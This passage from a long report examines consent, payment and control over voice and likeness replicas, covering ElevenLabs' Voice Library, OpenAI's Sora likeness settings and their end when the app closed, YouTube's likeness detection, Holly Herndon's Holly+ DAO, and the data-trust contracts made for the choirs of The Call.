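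Of the six services, Lovo has since gone bankrupt, and Meta bought the company behind PlayHT in 2025. Consumer Reports does not appear to have repeated the test, so it is unclear how many of the remaining companies would pass it now. At least one newer product, Alania-2, still accepts the customer's word for an instant clone.

### What voice actors want

Interviews with voice actors suggest that they want more from a licence than payment. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professionals for *PRAC3*, a study of the risks that actors face when their recordings become data for AI. The actors worried about hearing their voices in erotic material, offensive political messages and scams, and about being blamed for words they had never said. Few had a lawyer or a union to turn to. *PRAC3* proposes adding privacy, reputation and accountability to the usual demands for consent, credit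 and compensation. The interviews identify concerns that a contract would need to address, though 20 are too few to show how common those concerns are.

The ElevenLabs library does best on consent and compensation. Contributors must pass an identity check, and they earn money whenever a paying customer uses their voice. Some get credit, as Bogart does by using her real name, though the company may rename any voice without asking. Contributors' reputations depend on moderation software that can miss misuse. Accountability is weakest, because the addendum gives contributors no right to learn who generated a harmful clip. The Iconic Marketplace addresses most of these concerns by letting the rights holder know the customer and the project in advance.

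### Easy entry and one-sided terms

The library's main advantage is that almost anyone can join. Barlow had wanted to do voice work for years but found the usual route discouraging. He needed no agent or audition to put his voices in the library. Union agreements mostly help people who already get union work, whereas more than 10,400 people earn something through ElevenLabs. They chose individually to join, and because the licence is not exclusive, they can also sell their voices elsewhere.

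Individual choice works less well once contributors have joined. A contributor who picked a two-year notice period must let existing customers use her voice for two years after she leaves, but ElevenLabs may remove the voice at any time, with or without notice. It may also suspend her payments at its discretion, and she agrees that it owes her no other royalties. If she objects, she normally has to go to arbitration alone. Contributors outside Europe give up the right to join a class action unless they opt out of arbitration within 30 days of accepting the terms.

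Most contributors would have little leverage in threatening to leave ElevenLabs, because customers can quickly find a substitute by uploading an audio clip and searching the library for similar voices. A few contributors with the most popular voices may be able to bargain. Supporters of the marketplace could also argue that ElevenLabs needs good voices and would lose them if it cut the rates. Payouts doubled in the six months to about May 2026, so there is no sign yet that it has used its powers against contributors as a whole.

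The people who join also affect those who don't. Barlow now uses library voices for commercials and announcements at his radio station, which another station might have hired an actor to do. Carroll told Royle that she had been afraid of training her own replacement, but decided to take part because AI voices were already in use with or without her. Her reasoning makes sense for any individual voice actor, but if they all follow it, customers get a larger choice of cheap voices and each actor has less power to ask for a better rate. A union can set a minimum price to prevent that, but it binds only buyers who have signed the union's contract, and ElevenLabs' customers can choose from 17,500 voices without signing one.

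## Sora and permission set by each user

ElevenLabs' contributors set a few conditions and then let strangers pay to use their voices. OpenAI's Sora app, released on 30 September 2025, gave people more detailed control over their own faces and voices, though OpenAI's published rules offered them no payment. A user typed a description and the app generated a ten-second video with sound. Users could appear in their own videos and let other people include them in theirs. The app had a million downloads in under five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), even though new users needed an invitation.

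### How the likeness settings worked

OpenAI first called the likeness feature "cameo" and later renamed it "characters". A user who wanted to appear in videos recorded her face and voice in the app. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025), she had to follow a series of instructions to prove who she was. This made it harder to register somebody else's likeness.

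She then chose who could use it. OpenAI's *Characters* lists four options: only herself, people she approved, mutual followers, or everyone. She could add standing instructions, such as never to show her in political content or always to show her in a hat. OpenAI later added a "Strict mode" with tighter limits on users she did not follow. It restricted embarrassing scenes and major changes to her appearance, gender presentation or religion.

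Suppose she allowed mutual followers, and one of them made a video of her falling off a boat. Sora notified her and let her watch the video even if the follower had only saved a draft. She could delete it, report it, or withdraw permission for future videos. Nobody could download a draft that included her, so deleting the video while it was still a draft probably removed the only copy. Once the follower published it, other people could download it with a watermark, and deleting it from Sora did not remove their copies.

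Axios reported that people could approve each use of their likeness, but OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) describes only a right to review and delete videos after they are made. A Sora user therefore mainly approved people, whereas an actor on Narrativ approves scripts. This was reasonable for jokes between friends, who would not want to wait for permission each time, but it left more work for anyone who chose "everyone". *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the boxer and influencer Jake Paul gave OpenAI permission to use his likeness, and that videos soon showed him facing police over a fake hit-and-run and causing a scene on a plane. Paul seemed to enjoy them, but a person who did not would have had to keep checking for new ones.

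In October 2025 OpenAI let users create characters from pets and objects, each with its own permissions. eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* notes that Cameo, an app that sells videos from celebrities, had just sued OpenAI over the feature's name.

OpenAI also relaxed its rules on photographs. At launch, users could not make videos from photos with people in them. By 23 March 2026, OpenAI allowed this if the user stated that everyone shown had consented, according to its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). It applied stricter filters to these videos than to those made with a registered likeness. But it relied on the uploader's word about consent, as did most of the voice-cloning services that Consumer Reports tested. The published rules do not mention notifying the person in the photo.

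### Three rules that people confused

The likeness settings applied to living people who registered. OpenAI treated dead people and copyrighted characters differently, and changed its policies at different times.

| Subject | Position at launch, 30 September 2025 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | Opt-in, by registering a likeness | OpenAI announced stronger safeguards on 20 October 2025, and allowed uploaded photos of other people by 23 March 2026 |
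| Dead public figures | Users could generate many of them without permission | On 16 October 2025 OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. and said estates could ask it to block a likeness |
| Copyrighted characters | Opt-out, by the rights holder | On 3 October 2025 OpenAI promised rights holders control similar to opt-in |

Under Sora's opt-out rule for characters, a studio could not exclude all its works at once and had to report specific violations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*. Three days after launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "more granular control" in *Sora update #1*, including the choice to forbid a character altogether. He also planned to share revenue with rights holders who allowed their characters to appear.

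In a memo to members on 9 October, SAG-AFTRA's leaders objected to Sora's original opt-out rule for copyrighted material. "Opt-out isn't consent," they wrote, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s Sean Astin Condemns Sora 2’s ‘Opt-Out’ Copyright Model*. The same memo credited OpenAI with letting people opt in to the use of their likenesses. Creative Artists Agency (CAA) and United Talent Agency (UTA), which represent many film stars, nevertheless announced that they were opting their clients out of Sora. Under OpenAI's stated policy, actors who had never registered a likeness did not need to opt out. Some later press coverage added to the confusion by presenting opt-in for likenesses as a new policy.

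An actor playing a well-known character could fall under two of the rules. The studio usually owns the character, but the face belongs to the actor, so the studio's permission to use the character would not count as the actor's consent.

### Bryan Cranston and the joint statement

Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, had not registered his likeness, so Sora should have refused to generate him. During the invitation-only launch, users made videos of him anyway. One showed him taking a selfie with Michael Jackson, according to The Verge's *Bryan Cranston and SAG-AFTRA say OpenAI is taking their deepfake concerns seriously*.

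The likeness settings could not have prevented this, because they controlled only the use of a recording that a person had chosen to supply. People who had not supplied one depended on OpenAI's filters, which checked the user's request and then the finished video. The model could probably produce Cranston's face because its training data included pictures or footage of him. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI trained the model partly on publicly available internet data. Opt-in applied to the model's output, but Cranston had no equivalent choice about training.

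OpenAI had tested its filters before launch with thousands of prompts designed to get past them. For sexual content that used a person's likeness, the filters blocked 98.4% of unsafe results. The published results cover sexual content, violence, self-harm, extremism and political persuasion. They do not include the figure that would have mattered most to Cranston, which is how often the filters stopped inoffensive videos of real people who had not consented.

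Cranston took the problem to his union, SAG-AFTRA. On 20 October 2025, he and the union issued a joint statement with OpenAI, UTA, CAA and the Association of Talent Agents (SAG-AFTRA, 2025). OpenAI expressed regret for the "unintentional generations", said it had strengthened its safeguards, and promised to respond quickly to complaints. According to the statement, OpenAI had required opt-in for voices and likenesses from the start.

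The pressure therefore changed how OpenAI enforced its rule more than the rule itself. Better filters could stop many videos before anyone saw them, while a person acting alone could report them one at a time. The statement promised protection for "all artists, performers, and individuals", so people outside the union could benefit. But it was much weaker than a collective agreement because it did not explain what OpenAI had changed, let the union test the filters, or provide a penalty or arbitration if they failed again. OpenAI does not appear to have published later test results showing how much the filters improved.

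It is harder to tell how far organised pressure changed the rule on copyrighted characters. Altman announced the new approach before the Motion Picture Association, CAA and SAG-AFTRA objected publicly the following week. He said OpenAI had been listening to rights holders, so private complaints may have played a part. By 20 October OpenAI had also said it would block well-known characters from its public feed and remove existing videos that broke its rules, according to MPR News' *Hollywood pushes OpenAI for consent* (2025).

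### Martin Luther King Jr. and control over the dead

Dead people cannot record a likeness or choose a privacy setting. OpenAI's launch documents described a block on public figures without mentioning an exception for the dead, but users could generate videos of Fred Rogers, Tupac Shakur, Robin Williams and others. Williams's daughter Zelda had no setting to prevent people from making videos of him, and she publicly asked fans to stop sending her what she called "horrible slop".

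Sora videos showed Martin Luther King Jr. making racist remarks, stealing from a grocery store and speeding away from police, according to WBHM's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*. King's estate complained, and on 16 October 2025 the estate and OpenAI jointly announced that Sora would stop depicting him while the company improved its safeguards for historical figures.

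OpenAI argued that people had "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but accepted that public figures and their families should ultimately control the use of their likenesses. King's daughter Bernice, a lawyer and minister, answered that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech". She pointed out that her father had never held elected office and that many states let heirs control a dead person's likeness.

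The announcement gave estates an opt-out, so an heir had to know about Sora and contact OpenAI. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the company did not explain who counted as a historical figure or whether it would decide requests one by one. An opt-out favours the families of famous people, who often have lawyers and an organised estate. Requiring consent for all the dead would have protected more families, but it would also have let heirs prevent satire or criticism and blocked videos of people with no known heirs.

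The pause also came too late to stop copies already circulating. One video, which showed King swearing during his most famous speech, appeared in the replies to OpenAI's announcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025). Still, the estate obtained a block on new videos of King, which no user's settings could have provided. OPB's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (March 2026) reported that OpenAI had restricted videos of public figures only after protests from estates and the actors' union.

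### Settings on one service, and YouTube's search for copies

The main objection to permission settings like Sora's is that each binds only one service. Choosing "only me" on Sora did not restrict another company's video generator or a model running on somebody's own computer. Anyone who wanted the same protection everywhere would have to register with every service and give each one a recording of their face and voice, and many services offer no such setting.

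OpenAI does not appear to have answered this objection directly. Its closest reply is its support for the NO FAKES Act, the proposed federal law on replicas, which it endorsed again in the joint statement with Cranston. The Act would also apply to other companies, but it has not yet become law.

OpenAI also put visible watermarks and hidden data in Sora videos, and kept internal search tools that could trace them. These measures could help show that a clip found elsewhere came from Sora, but they did not identify replicas made with other generators or remove copies from other sites.

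YouTube instead searches for replicas that people have already uploaded. In October 2025 it began offering likeness detection to creators in its Partner Program, which lets them earn money from their videos. A creator submits a photo ID and a short video of their face. YouTube's software compares the face with uploaded videos and shows the creator possible matches. The creator reviews each one and can ask YouTube to remove it, make a copyright claim if it uses their footage, or leave it online.

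| | Sora's likeness settings | YouTube's likeness detection |
|---|---|---|
| When they apply | Before and after a user makes a video | After someone uploads a video |
| Which replicas they cover | Those made with Sora | Those on YouTube, whichever program made them |
| What the person must do | Register, choose permissions and check videos | Register, review matches and request removal |
| Who decides on deletion | The person, for videos using their registered likeness | YouTube, after a request |

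YouTube's system could find a replica made with a program that did not require the subject's consent. This partly addresses the concern of Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of SAG-AFTRA, who said during the dispute over Sora that rights holders could not feasibly find every use of their material. However, people may watch and copy a video before its subject sees the match. At launch, the system looked for faces, so it could miss a video that used only a cloned voice. It could also return genuine clips of the creator, who had to tell them apart from replicas.

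YouTube does not have to grant every removal request. It considers whether a video is parody or satire, for example, which protects some legitimate uses but gives the person depicted less control than Sora's delete button did. Sora's settings limit what people can make, so they could work together with YouTube's detection, which checks what people publish there, but neither covers the rest of the internet.

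### The closure of Sora

On 24 March 2026, the day after publishing its rules on photos of other people, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app used a lot of computing power, and the company wanted to focus on other products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). The closure therefore does not show that the likeness settings failed.

The app and website shut down on 26 April 2026, less than seven months after launch, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. OpenAI scheduled the API, which let developers build the model into their own software, to end on 24 September. The likeness settings ended with the app, about six months after Astin said in the joint statement that OpenAI's opt-in policy "must be durable".

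OpenAI promised to permanently delete "any data associated with your use of Sora" once any final period for exporting data had passed. That wording should cover the recordings people made to register their likenesses, although it does not name them. OpenAI gives no deletion date and does not appear to have announced that the deletion is complete, so former users cannot tell whether it still has their recordings.

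Deleting the recordings would prevent OpenAI from using them again, but it would not affect videos people had already downloaded. A former user who finds an old Sora video of herself on another site can no longer use the app to look up who made it, and has to ask that site to remove it.

The Sora model may return under another company. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI hoped to bring it back. OpenAI was in talks with a start-up founded by the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Sora leader Bill Peebles and the investor Sujay Jaswa, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026). The start-up would adapt Sora for filmmakers, but the two sides had not settled whether the start-up would receive the model's parameters. The joint statement with Cranston does not require a new operator to keep OpenAI's opt-in policy. Outside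 SAG-AFTRA's contracts, actors would depend on the start-up's own rules.

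## Holly+, a singer's voice governed by vote

Sora's users lost their permission settings when OpenAI closed the app. The American composer and singer Holly Herndon had earlier tried to entrust her digital voice to a group that could outlast both her and any one company. In July 2021 she released Holly+, a voice model that anyone could use for free, and announced a DAO whose members would vote on which of the resulting works counted as official. She developed the project with her partner Mat Dryhurst, an artist and technologist.

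### A free tool and an official stamp

Holly+ takes sound as input, unlike the text-to-speech systems that companies such as ElevenLabs sell. A user uploads a recording of up to five minutes, such as a guitar part or a whole band, and downloads a version sung in Herndon's voice. According to Herndon's founding post, *Holly+*, the model keeps the pitches and rhythms of the upload and adds textures from her singing. The start-up Never Before Heard Sounds trained the model on several hours of her isolated vocals and ran it on its own servers.

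The first model sounded like an electronically processed choir. A second, made with the Barcelona company Voctro Labs, used Herndon's natural singing voice. This model can work in real time, so the audience hears Herndon's voice when another performer sings into a microphone (Obrist and Denny, 2023, *Holly Herndon*).

People could use the tool without asking the DAO. They needed its approval only for their work to count as an official Holly+ release and be sold as an NFT, a blockchain record of who owns a particular digital work. In *Holly Herndon on vocal deep fakes and launching her digital twin Holly+* (Yalcinkaya, 2021), Dryhurst explained that approval was meant to let someone who heard Holly+ "saying something strange" check whether the recording was DAO-approved or a bootleg.

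The members' vote therefore could not take an offensive song off the internet. It could only deny the song official status, which helps if listeners know that the DAO exists and think to check whether it approved the song. OpenAI's filters were meant to stop people from making unwanted videos of Bryan Cranston, whereas Herndon let people make almost anything with her voice and relied on official status to protect her reputation.

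She also had a commercial reason for being generous. She believed the law already gave public figures exclusive commercial rights in their voices, and that free use would make hers better known and so raise the value of the certified works. Her founding post said that only the voice's owners and stewards could profit from works made with it. The Holly+ auction site, which opened soon afterwards, had looser rules. Artists who submitted a work could still release it on an album or a streaming service, and did not have to credit Holly+. The DAO's income therefore depended on collectors who would pay extra for an approved version of a work they could hear elsewhere.

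### Who could vote, and on what

A token called VOICE gave its holders votes. Herndon planned to give it to collectors of her art, friends and family of the project, and artists she had selected to work with the voice. People could not simply sign up, and Dryhurst said the DAO was for those who understood the project and would come to understand Herndon well enough to look after it. By 2022, "hundreds of people" had a share in governing the voice, according to STARTS Prize's *Holly+*, a page about an art and technology award the project won that year. About two years after the launch, Herndon told Orozco that she had never met many of them.

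The founding post, the auction rules and later interviews describe this division of powers:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Making something with the free tool | Anyone |
| Approving a work for official release and sale | DAO members, subject to Herndon's veto |
| Spending the DAO's money on new tools | DAO members |
| Using Herndon's physical voice | Herndon alone |
| Controlling the voice model after Herndon's death | DAO members |

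The veto does not appear in the founding post, but Herndon described it to Orozco as something she "may never use". Because of the veto, an official release needs both the members' approval and at least her tacit consent. She also keeps the rights to the voice model for life, so while she is alive the members are closer to a selection committee than to owners.

In *Caring Trouble and Musical AI*, Cotton and Tatar (2023) argue that the DAO did not substantially decentralise decisions. Herndon and the developer had already decided how the model worked, how people could use it and what role the members would have. Members could judge finished works but had no say in how the model developed. Cotton and Tatar relied on public information and may understate the members' formal powers, since Herndon had promised them votes on new tools. However, the DAO had very little money to build tools, so those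 votes would have had little effect.

Herndon's arrangement also differs from a union like SAG-AFTRA, whose members vote on contracts that govern their own voices. Holly+ members contributed no recordings and vote on the use of Herndon's voice, so if they approve something embarrassing, she bears most of the harm. To discourage them from approving bad art, Herndon gave them a financial interest through the VOICE token, which she expected to gain value as the official works did. That incentive works only if members care about the token's value, and it rewards them for protecting the voice as an asset, which may not always match what Herndon would want.

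The most unusual part of the plan was that the DAO's stewards would govern Herndon's voice after her death. She wrote that families who inherit music catalogues often try to maximize short-term income. She preferred stewards who knew her work and would have to debate their decisions. Under the Hollywood contract, consent passes to the actor's representative, and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate spoke for him when Sora users made videos of him. A DAO would replace that single representative with a vote of several hundred people. The founding post only states this intention, and Herndon would still need a will or a contract to carry it out.

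### Dividing a sale of 10 ETH

The auction site promised 50% of the profit from each approved work to the artist who made it, 40% to the DAO and 10% to Herndon. Payment was in ether (ETH), the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. If a collector later resold the work, 10% of the resale price would be split the same way. The table ignores fees and assumes that a work first sells for 10 ETH and then resells for 20 ETH.

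| | Artist | DAO | Herndon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale at 10 ETH | 5 ETH | 4 ETH | 1 ETH |
| Resale at 20 ETH, with a royalty of 2 ETH | 1 ETH | 0.8 ETH | 0.2 ETH |

Accounts differ on what happens to the DAO's 4 ETH. The Quietus' *Holly Herndon Launches AI Twin, Holly+* reported that members would divide it among themselves, and TIME gave a similar account in 2023. According to the auction site, it goes to a common treasury that pays for new tools, and Dryhurst told Yalcinkaya the same. Herndon's founding post contains both versions. The auction rules are probably the best guide to what happened, because artists submitted their work under them.

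The difference could affect how members vote. If 400 members split 4 ETH equally, each would get 0.01 ETH, or about $30 at $3,000 per ether, a typical price in early 2022. That is a small reward for listening to submissions, but it would still give members a reason to choose songs likely to sell. A treasury would pay members nothing directly, but the whole 4 ETH, about $12,000, could go towards a better voice model.

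Other singers have shared revenue from their voices without a DAO. Grimes and Sevdaliza released models of their voices and asked for about half the royalties on songs made with them, according to *Music and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The DAO's distinctive task was judging the works, which took more labour than dividing the money.

### What the DAO did

The first auction offered two voice models as NFTs, one of Herndon's speaking voice and one of her raw singing voice. According to Water & Music's *Music DAO Deep Dives, Pt. 10*, which is based on an interview with Dryhurst, the sale had raised 15 ETH (about $45,000 at the same exchange rate) eight months after the launch. Only the speaking model had sold, because the singing model had not reached its 15 ETH reserve, the lowest price the seller would accept.

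Dryhurst said the money had "barely been enough to mint tokens and pay someone part time" for administration. Recording tokens and votes on Ethereum required fees, and somebody had to look after the members. He said successful DAOs generally had people working on them full time. Letting the public trade VOICE might have raised more money, but he worried that speculation would bring the project under securities law.

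Members had decided very little by then. They voted on small matters, such as how to structure the first sale, by adding emoji to messages on Discord, a chat service. A company for the DAO existed, but the blockchain voting system Herndon had announced was not yet running. An emoji vote cannot move money or issue an NFT, so members depended on Herndon and Dryhurst to carry out their decisions. Dryhurst defended the slow pace as a way to avoid risks in a new field.

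It is fairly clear that about 70 works were approved. According to the STARTS Prize page, 70 had sold by 2022. TIME reported in 2023 that 71 had been officially released and that most had sold. The two accounts disagree slightly about sales, but together they suggest that nearly all the approvals came in the project's first year or so, even though many more were promised on the prize page.

Neither account gives the prices, the number of submissions or the number of people who voted. According to TIME, the members turned down offensive and tasteless songs, but without the number of rejections it is impossible to tell whether they chose 71 works from thousands or approved nearly everything they received.

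### How 92 other DAOs fared

Holly+ is a single case run by two artists with unusual skills, so its difficulties may not generalize to other DAOs. *The rise and fall of DAOstack* (Davó et al., 2025) provides a broader test. DAOstack, which Holly+ did not use, was a platform that let groups set up a DAO without writing their own code. It raised $30 million in 2018 by selling tokens, and its last users left in 2023.

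The researchers analysed the blockchain records of all 92 DAOs on the platform, which show every proposal and vote. They interviewed six of its core users. Half of the DAOs had three members or fewer, and only six had more than 100. Many were probably trials, so the researchers excluded any DAO with no proposals or fewer than three voters. They then combined several that belonged to the same organisation, which left 23.

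Only nine of the 23 DAOs were active for more than a year, and four for more than two years. About 65% of members never voted, and the average proposal drew votes from 8% of members. If Holly+ had 300 members and the same turnout, 24 people would decide whether a song was official. A DAO could still work with low turnout. The most active, dxDAO, handled 2,356 proposals with average participation of 0.8%.

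Voting power was often concentrated as well. One measure of this is the Nakamoto coefficient, the smallest number of members who together hold more than half the votes. In dxDAO's main group, 16 of 489 members could outvote everybody else. Larger DAOs tended to be less equal, although in one with 268 members, a majority required at least 62. One interviewee called the system "a rich men's game". Others described members lobbying for votes in private messages before a proposal came up.

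DAOstack had guarded against this by barring members from selling or giving away their voting power. For Holly+, Herndon chose a standard type of token that people can normally trade, so a wealthy collector could in principle buy other members' votes. Her veto protects the voice from such a buyer while she is alive. After her death, when the members are supposed to take over, nobody would hold the veto unless she passed it on.

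The study is a limited guide to other DAOs because it covers one failed platform and relies on blockchain records, which leave out what members say to each other elsewhere. High fees also discouraged voting on DAOstack, whereas newer systems such as Snapshot let members vote for free. That would have reduced one of the costs Dryhurst complained about. Still, abandonment seems common on other platforms too. Davó and colleagues found that fewer than 5% of the DAOs on two larger rivals, Aragon and DAOhaus, had been active in the year to June 2024.

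### Herndon's and Dryhurst's own verdicts

Herndon told Orozco that she was "really happy with the first experiment". Without a DAO, she said, she could not have afforded to try the arrangement, because she and Dryhurst would have had to handle contracts and payments by hand. Her account is compatible with Dryhurst's complaint about costs because they were talking about different work. Software can divide a payment among an artist, a treasury and a singer, but it cannot easily decide whether a song is in good taste or keep several hundred people interested in a project that rarely needs them.

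Herndon was less sure about the effect on her as an artist. At the launch, she told Sosnovskaya (2021) in *Holly Herndon for One for All* that trying to please a crowd was a danger, and that artists need time away from their audience and the freedom to challenge it. Holly+ limited this danger by not giving the DAO control over her own singing. In 2023 she told TIME that hearing other people perform in her voice was far more interesting than trying to control it.

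In a July 2025 interview, Dryhurst said he was "not as idealistic" about DAOs as he had been, though still interested (Chiou, 2025, *In Conversation With*). He thought that some had done good work but many had collapsed, and that a group that forms for a purpose and then dissolves may be a success. He also warned that some NFT projects had promised to last forever and had become a burden to their founders.

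Herndon was born in 1980, so a DAO meant to inherit her voice may have to last forty years or more before it does. Only four of the 23 active DAOstack organisations lasted more than two years. The group would need new members as the first ones died or lost interest, and money to keep the voice model usable on future computers.

It is unclear whether the DAO still meets. There appear to be no public reports of a Holly+ vote or sale in 2026, although a closed Discord group could be active without outsiders knowing. Dryhurst has not turned against NFTs. In Meier's *Who Shapes Culture?* (2026), he described them as one of the few parts of the art world "still standing". But he and Herndon have moved on to training models with choirs, most recently at a museum in Düsseldorf, according to Artdaily's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst transform K21 gallery* (2026). An inactive DAO would affect Herndon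 little for now, because she holds the rights to the voice model herself. If it never revives, she will need to find another heir for those rights.

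## The choirs of The Call and their data trust

Holly Herndon can control Holly+ because it copies only her voice. For *The Call*, which the Serpentine gallery in London exhibited from October 2024 to February 2025, she and Mat Dryhurst trained AI models on hundreds of singers from 15 UK choirs. No single singer could reasonably control such a model, and listeners would struggle to pick out most of the individual voices in its output. The Serpentine tried to give the singers a collective say over their recordings, in an experiment that drew on the idea of a data trust.

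### Pooling rights under a trustee

In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix and the computer scientist Neil Lawrence proposed that people give their data rights to a trustee, who would use them on everyone's behalf. They argued that European data protection law gives people rights that are hard to use alone. Asking a company to disclose or erase data takes time and knowledge, and one request changes little. Equity's data access campaign tried to coordinate such requests, though each member still had to make their own.

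Delacroix and Lawrence did not think owning data would help much. They compared data to a river, where people who own land on the bank may use the water but have to consider everyone upstream and downstream. An owner would also have to keep track of every company using the data, which few people have time to do. A trustee could do this for thousands of people at once, and negotiate with companies on terms that members accepted when they joined the trust.

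They wanted many trusts with different aims. One might allow medical research and refuse advertising, while another might ask for payment. People could choose a trust that suited them and switch if they were dissatisfied. Companies and researchers would benefit too, because they could agree on terms once for a large pool of data instead of seeking consent from each person.

In an ordinary trust, a person called the settlor hands property to a trustee, who manages it for the beneficiaries, as when parents leave a house to a trustee for their children. The trustee owes the beneficiaries undivided loyalty, so it may not put its own interests or anyone else's ahead of theirs. According to the Data Trusts Initiative (2021), a research programme hosted at the University of Cambridge, the burden of proof in a dispute would fall on the trustee. The trustee's duty is much stronger than the one ElevenLabs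 owes the contributors to its Voice Library.

Data fits awkwardly into trust law, which developed to manage things like land and money. English courts have generally been reluctant to treat information as property. Delacroix and Lawrence answered that a data trust would hold people's legal rights over their data, so the data itself need not be property. But people would then need to be able to transfer those rights to someone else. *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, a report for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), treats it as an open legal question whether they can.

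A further problem is that one person's data can be hard to separate from other people's, and a choir recording is an extreme case. If a singer wants her voice erased from a recording of forty people, in practice the other thirty-nine voices have to be erased too.

Many projects have called themselves data trusts without using trust law. Porcaro (2021), in *In Trust, Data*, complains that the term has become a "catch-all brand" for arrangements that may not involve trust law. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) uses the term only for arrangements based on UK trust law, and treats cooperatives, companies and contracts as alternatives.

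### Recording the choirs

Herndon and Dryhurst wrote a songbook to provide good training material and travelled to each choir to record it. The choirs included the Carnoustie Choir in Scotland and the Open Arts Community Choir in Belfast. Eleven of the 15 belonged to Making Music, a membership body for music groups, according to Making Music's *The Call*.

At each session, eight soloists with headset microphones stood in a circle, surrounded by the rest of the choir. Four more microphones captured the whole choir. Another in the centre recorded sound from every direction, which the artists hoped would keep the recordings useful as technology improved. But from the second session onwards, two of the central microphone's channels contained the same signal, according to Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset*. The dataset has 483 recordings and takes up about 240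 gigabytes. Researchers at IRCAM, a French music research institute, and engineers at Stability AI worked with the artists to train models on the recordings.

The headset microphones put the soloists at greater risk of voice cloning than the other singers, because a clean recording of one person is enough to make a clone, whereas someone in the back row would be hard to isolate. The soloists therefore needed protection against replicas, and all the singers needed a say over the use of their recordings in AI training.

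The Serpentine hired Jennifer Ding as data steward, the choirs' main point of contact. She began with online meetings to explain how AI training works and ask the singers where they wanted more information or control. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) reports that some singers disliked hearing their performances called "data", a word they found "dehumanising" and "disembodied", although it also excited some of them.

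### What the singers wanted

Ding's team then sent out a survey. Only 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst using the recordings to train a model for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with other people training on them. Over 92% were interested in credit for their choir, compared with 34% for credit as individuals.

It is unclear how many people answered. Ding and colleagues write that the survey received "over 100 responses from each of the 15 choirs", which would mean more than 1,500 responses. Elsewhere they refer to "hundreds" of singers in the whole project, and few community choirs have over 100 members, let alone over 100 who fill in a survey. They probably mean just over 100 responses in total, with some from every choir. The difference is large:

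| Survey result | Share | People, if 100 answered | People, if 1,500 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncomfortable with the artists training a model | 4% | 4 | 60 |
| Uncomfortable with others training a model | over 25% | over 25 | over 375 |
| Interested in credit for the choir | over 92% | over 92 | over 1,380 |
| Interested in individual credit | 34% | 34 | 510 |

Even with 100 respondents, the gap between 4% and 25% is too wide to be due to chance, especially if the same people answered both questions. The gap supports Ding and colleagues' claim that a single choice to opt in or out misses something important, because many people's answers depended on who would use the recordings.

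The 4% is a poor guide to what singers in general think, because the artists had invited these choirs and people who strongly objected to AI could have stayed away. For the same reason, the 25% is probably too low for choir singers as a whole. The survey's introduction also said that the recordings "will be used to train an AI model", so respondents were judging a plan that was already going ahead, and their answers could mainly affect what happened after the exhibition.

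The team followed the survey with a poll on Polis, a website where people agree with, disagree with or pass on short statements, and can add their own. Its software groups people who voted alike. The team started the poll with 20 statements about possible users and uses of the dataset and the model. Only 37 people voted, casting more than 700 votes in total, or about 19 each.

The software found three groups among the 37 voters. One was fairly relaxed about sharing the recordings and models, while the other two opposed public sharing and profit-making uses. The groups averaged only about 12 members, so a few more voters could have changed their boundaries or their number. The poll shows that the singers disagreed and that a simple majority vote would have overruled some strongly held views, but not how common each view was among the hundreds who sang.

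About 90% of voters agreed that the dataset should go to users who comply with the licence terms. This result is weak because people could agree while wanting completely different terms. More usefully, around 80%, or roughly 30 people, were interested in non-commercial sharing if users credited the choirs and released their own work on the same conditions. Ding and colleagues concluded that a standard Creative Commons licence with those conditions would suit the group.

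### How the contracts fit together

The singers' preferences had no legal force by themselves, so the team worked with lawyers on a set of contracts centred on a company they called a trusted data intermediary. The company can sign contracts, license the dataset and take action against anyone who breaks the terms. Ding and colleagues name it as Serpentine LLC, while the dataset card lists SG Commerce Limited.

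| Agreement | Parties | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Performance Rights Agreement | Singers and the intermediary | Sets the terms for later uses, including who may use the recordings, security, credit and compensation |
| Data Rights Mandate | Soloists and the intermediary | Authorises the intermediary to exercise the soloists' data protection rights |
| Dataset licence | The intermediary and a developer | Permits training on stated conditions |

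The first agreement relies on performers' rights over copying. A developer normally has to copy recordings to train on them, so these rights give the intermediary something to license. Every choir member holds these rights, including those whom nobody could identify by ear.

The mandate is for soloists because data protection law covers only identifiable people. Each of the 15 choirs has eight soloists, so the mandate could cover about 120 people. It is also the part of the structure closest to the original proposal, because an intermediary can make requests for all the soloists together without relying on each of them to notice a problem. Because the soloists authorise someone to act for them, the mandate may avoid the harder question of whether they could transfer their rights altogether.

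#### The licence for developers

The licence that Serpentine Arts Technologies (2025) published in January 2025 allows people to train models for non-commercial art, education, research or private use. A student who wants to build a choir generator for her thesis, for example, must agree a licence period with the intermediary and store the recordings securely, in the UK or a country whose data protection the UK considers adequate. She may not share them or separate out a soloist. If she publishes her model, she must use a Creative Commons licence that requires credit, forbids commercial use and applies the same terms to anything made from the model.

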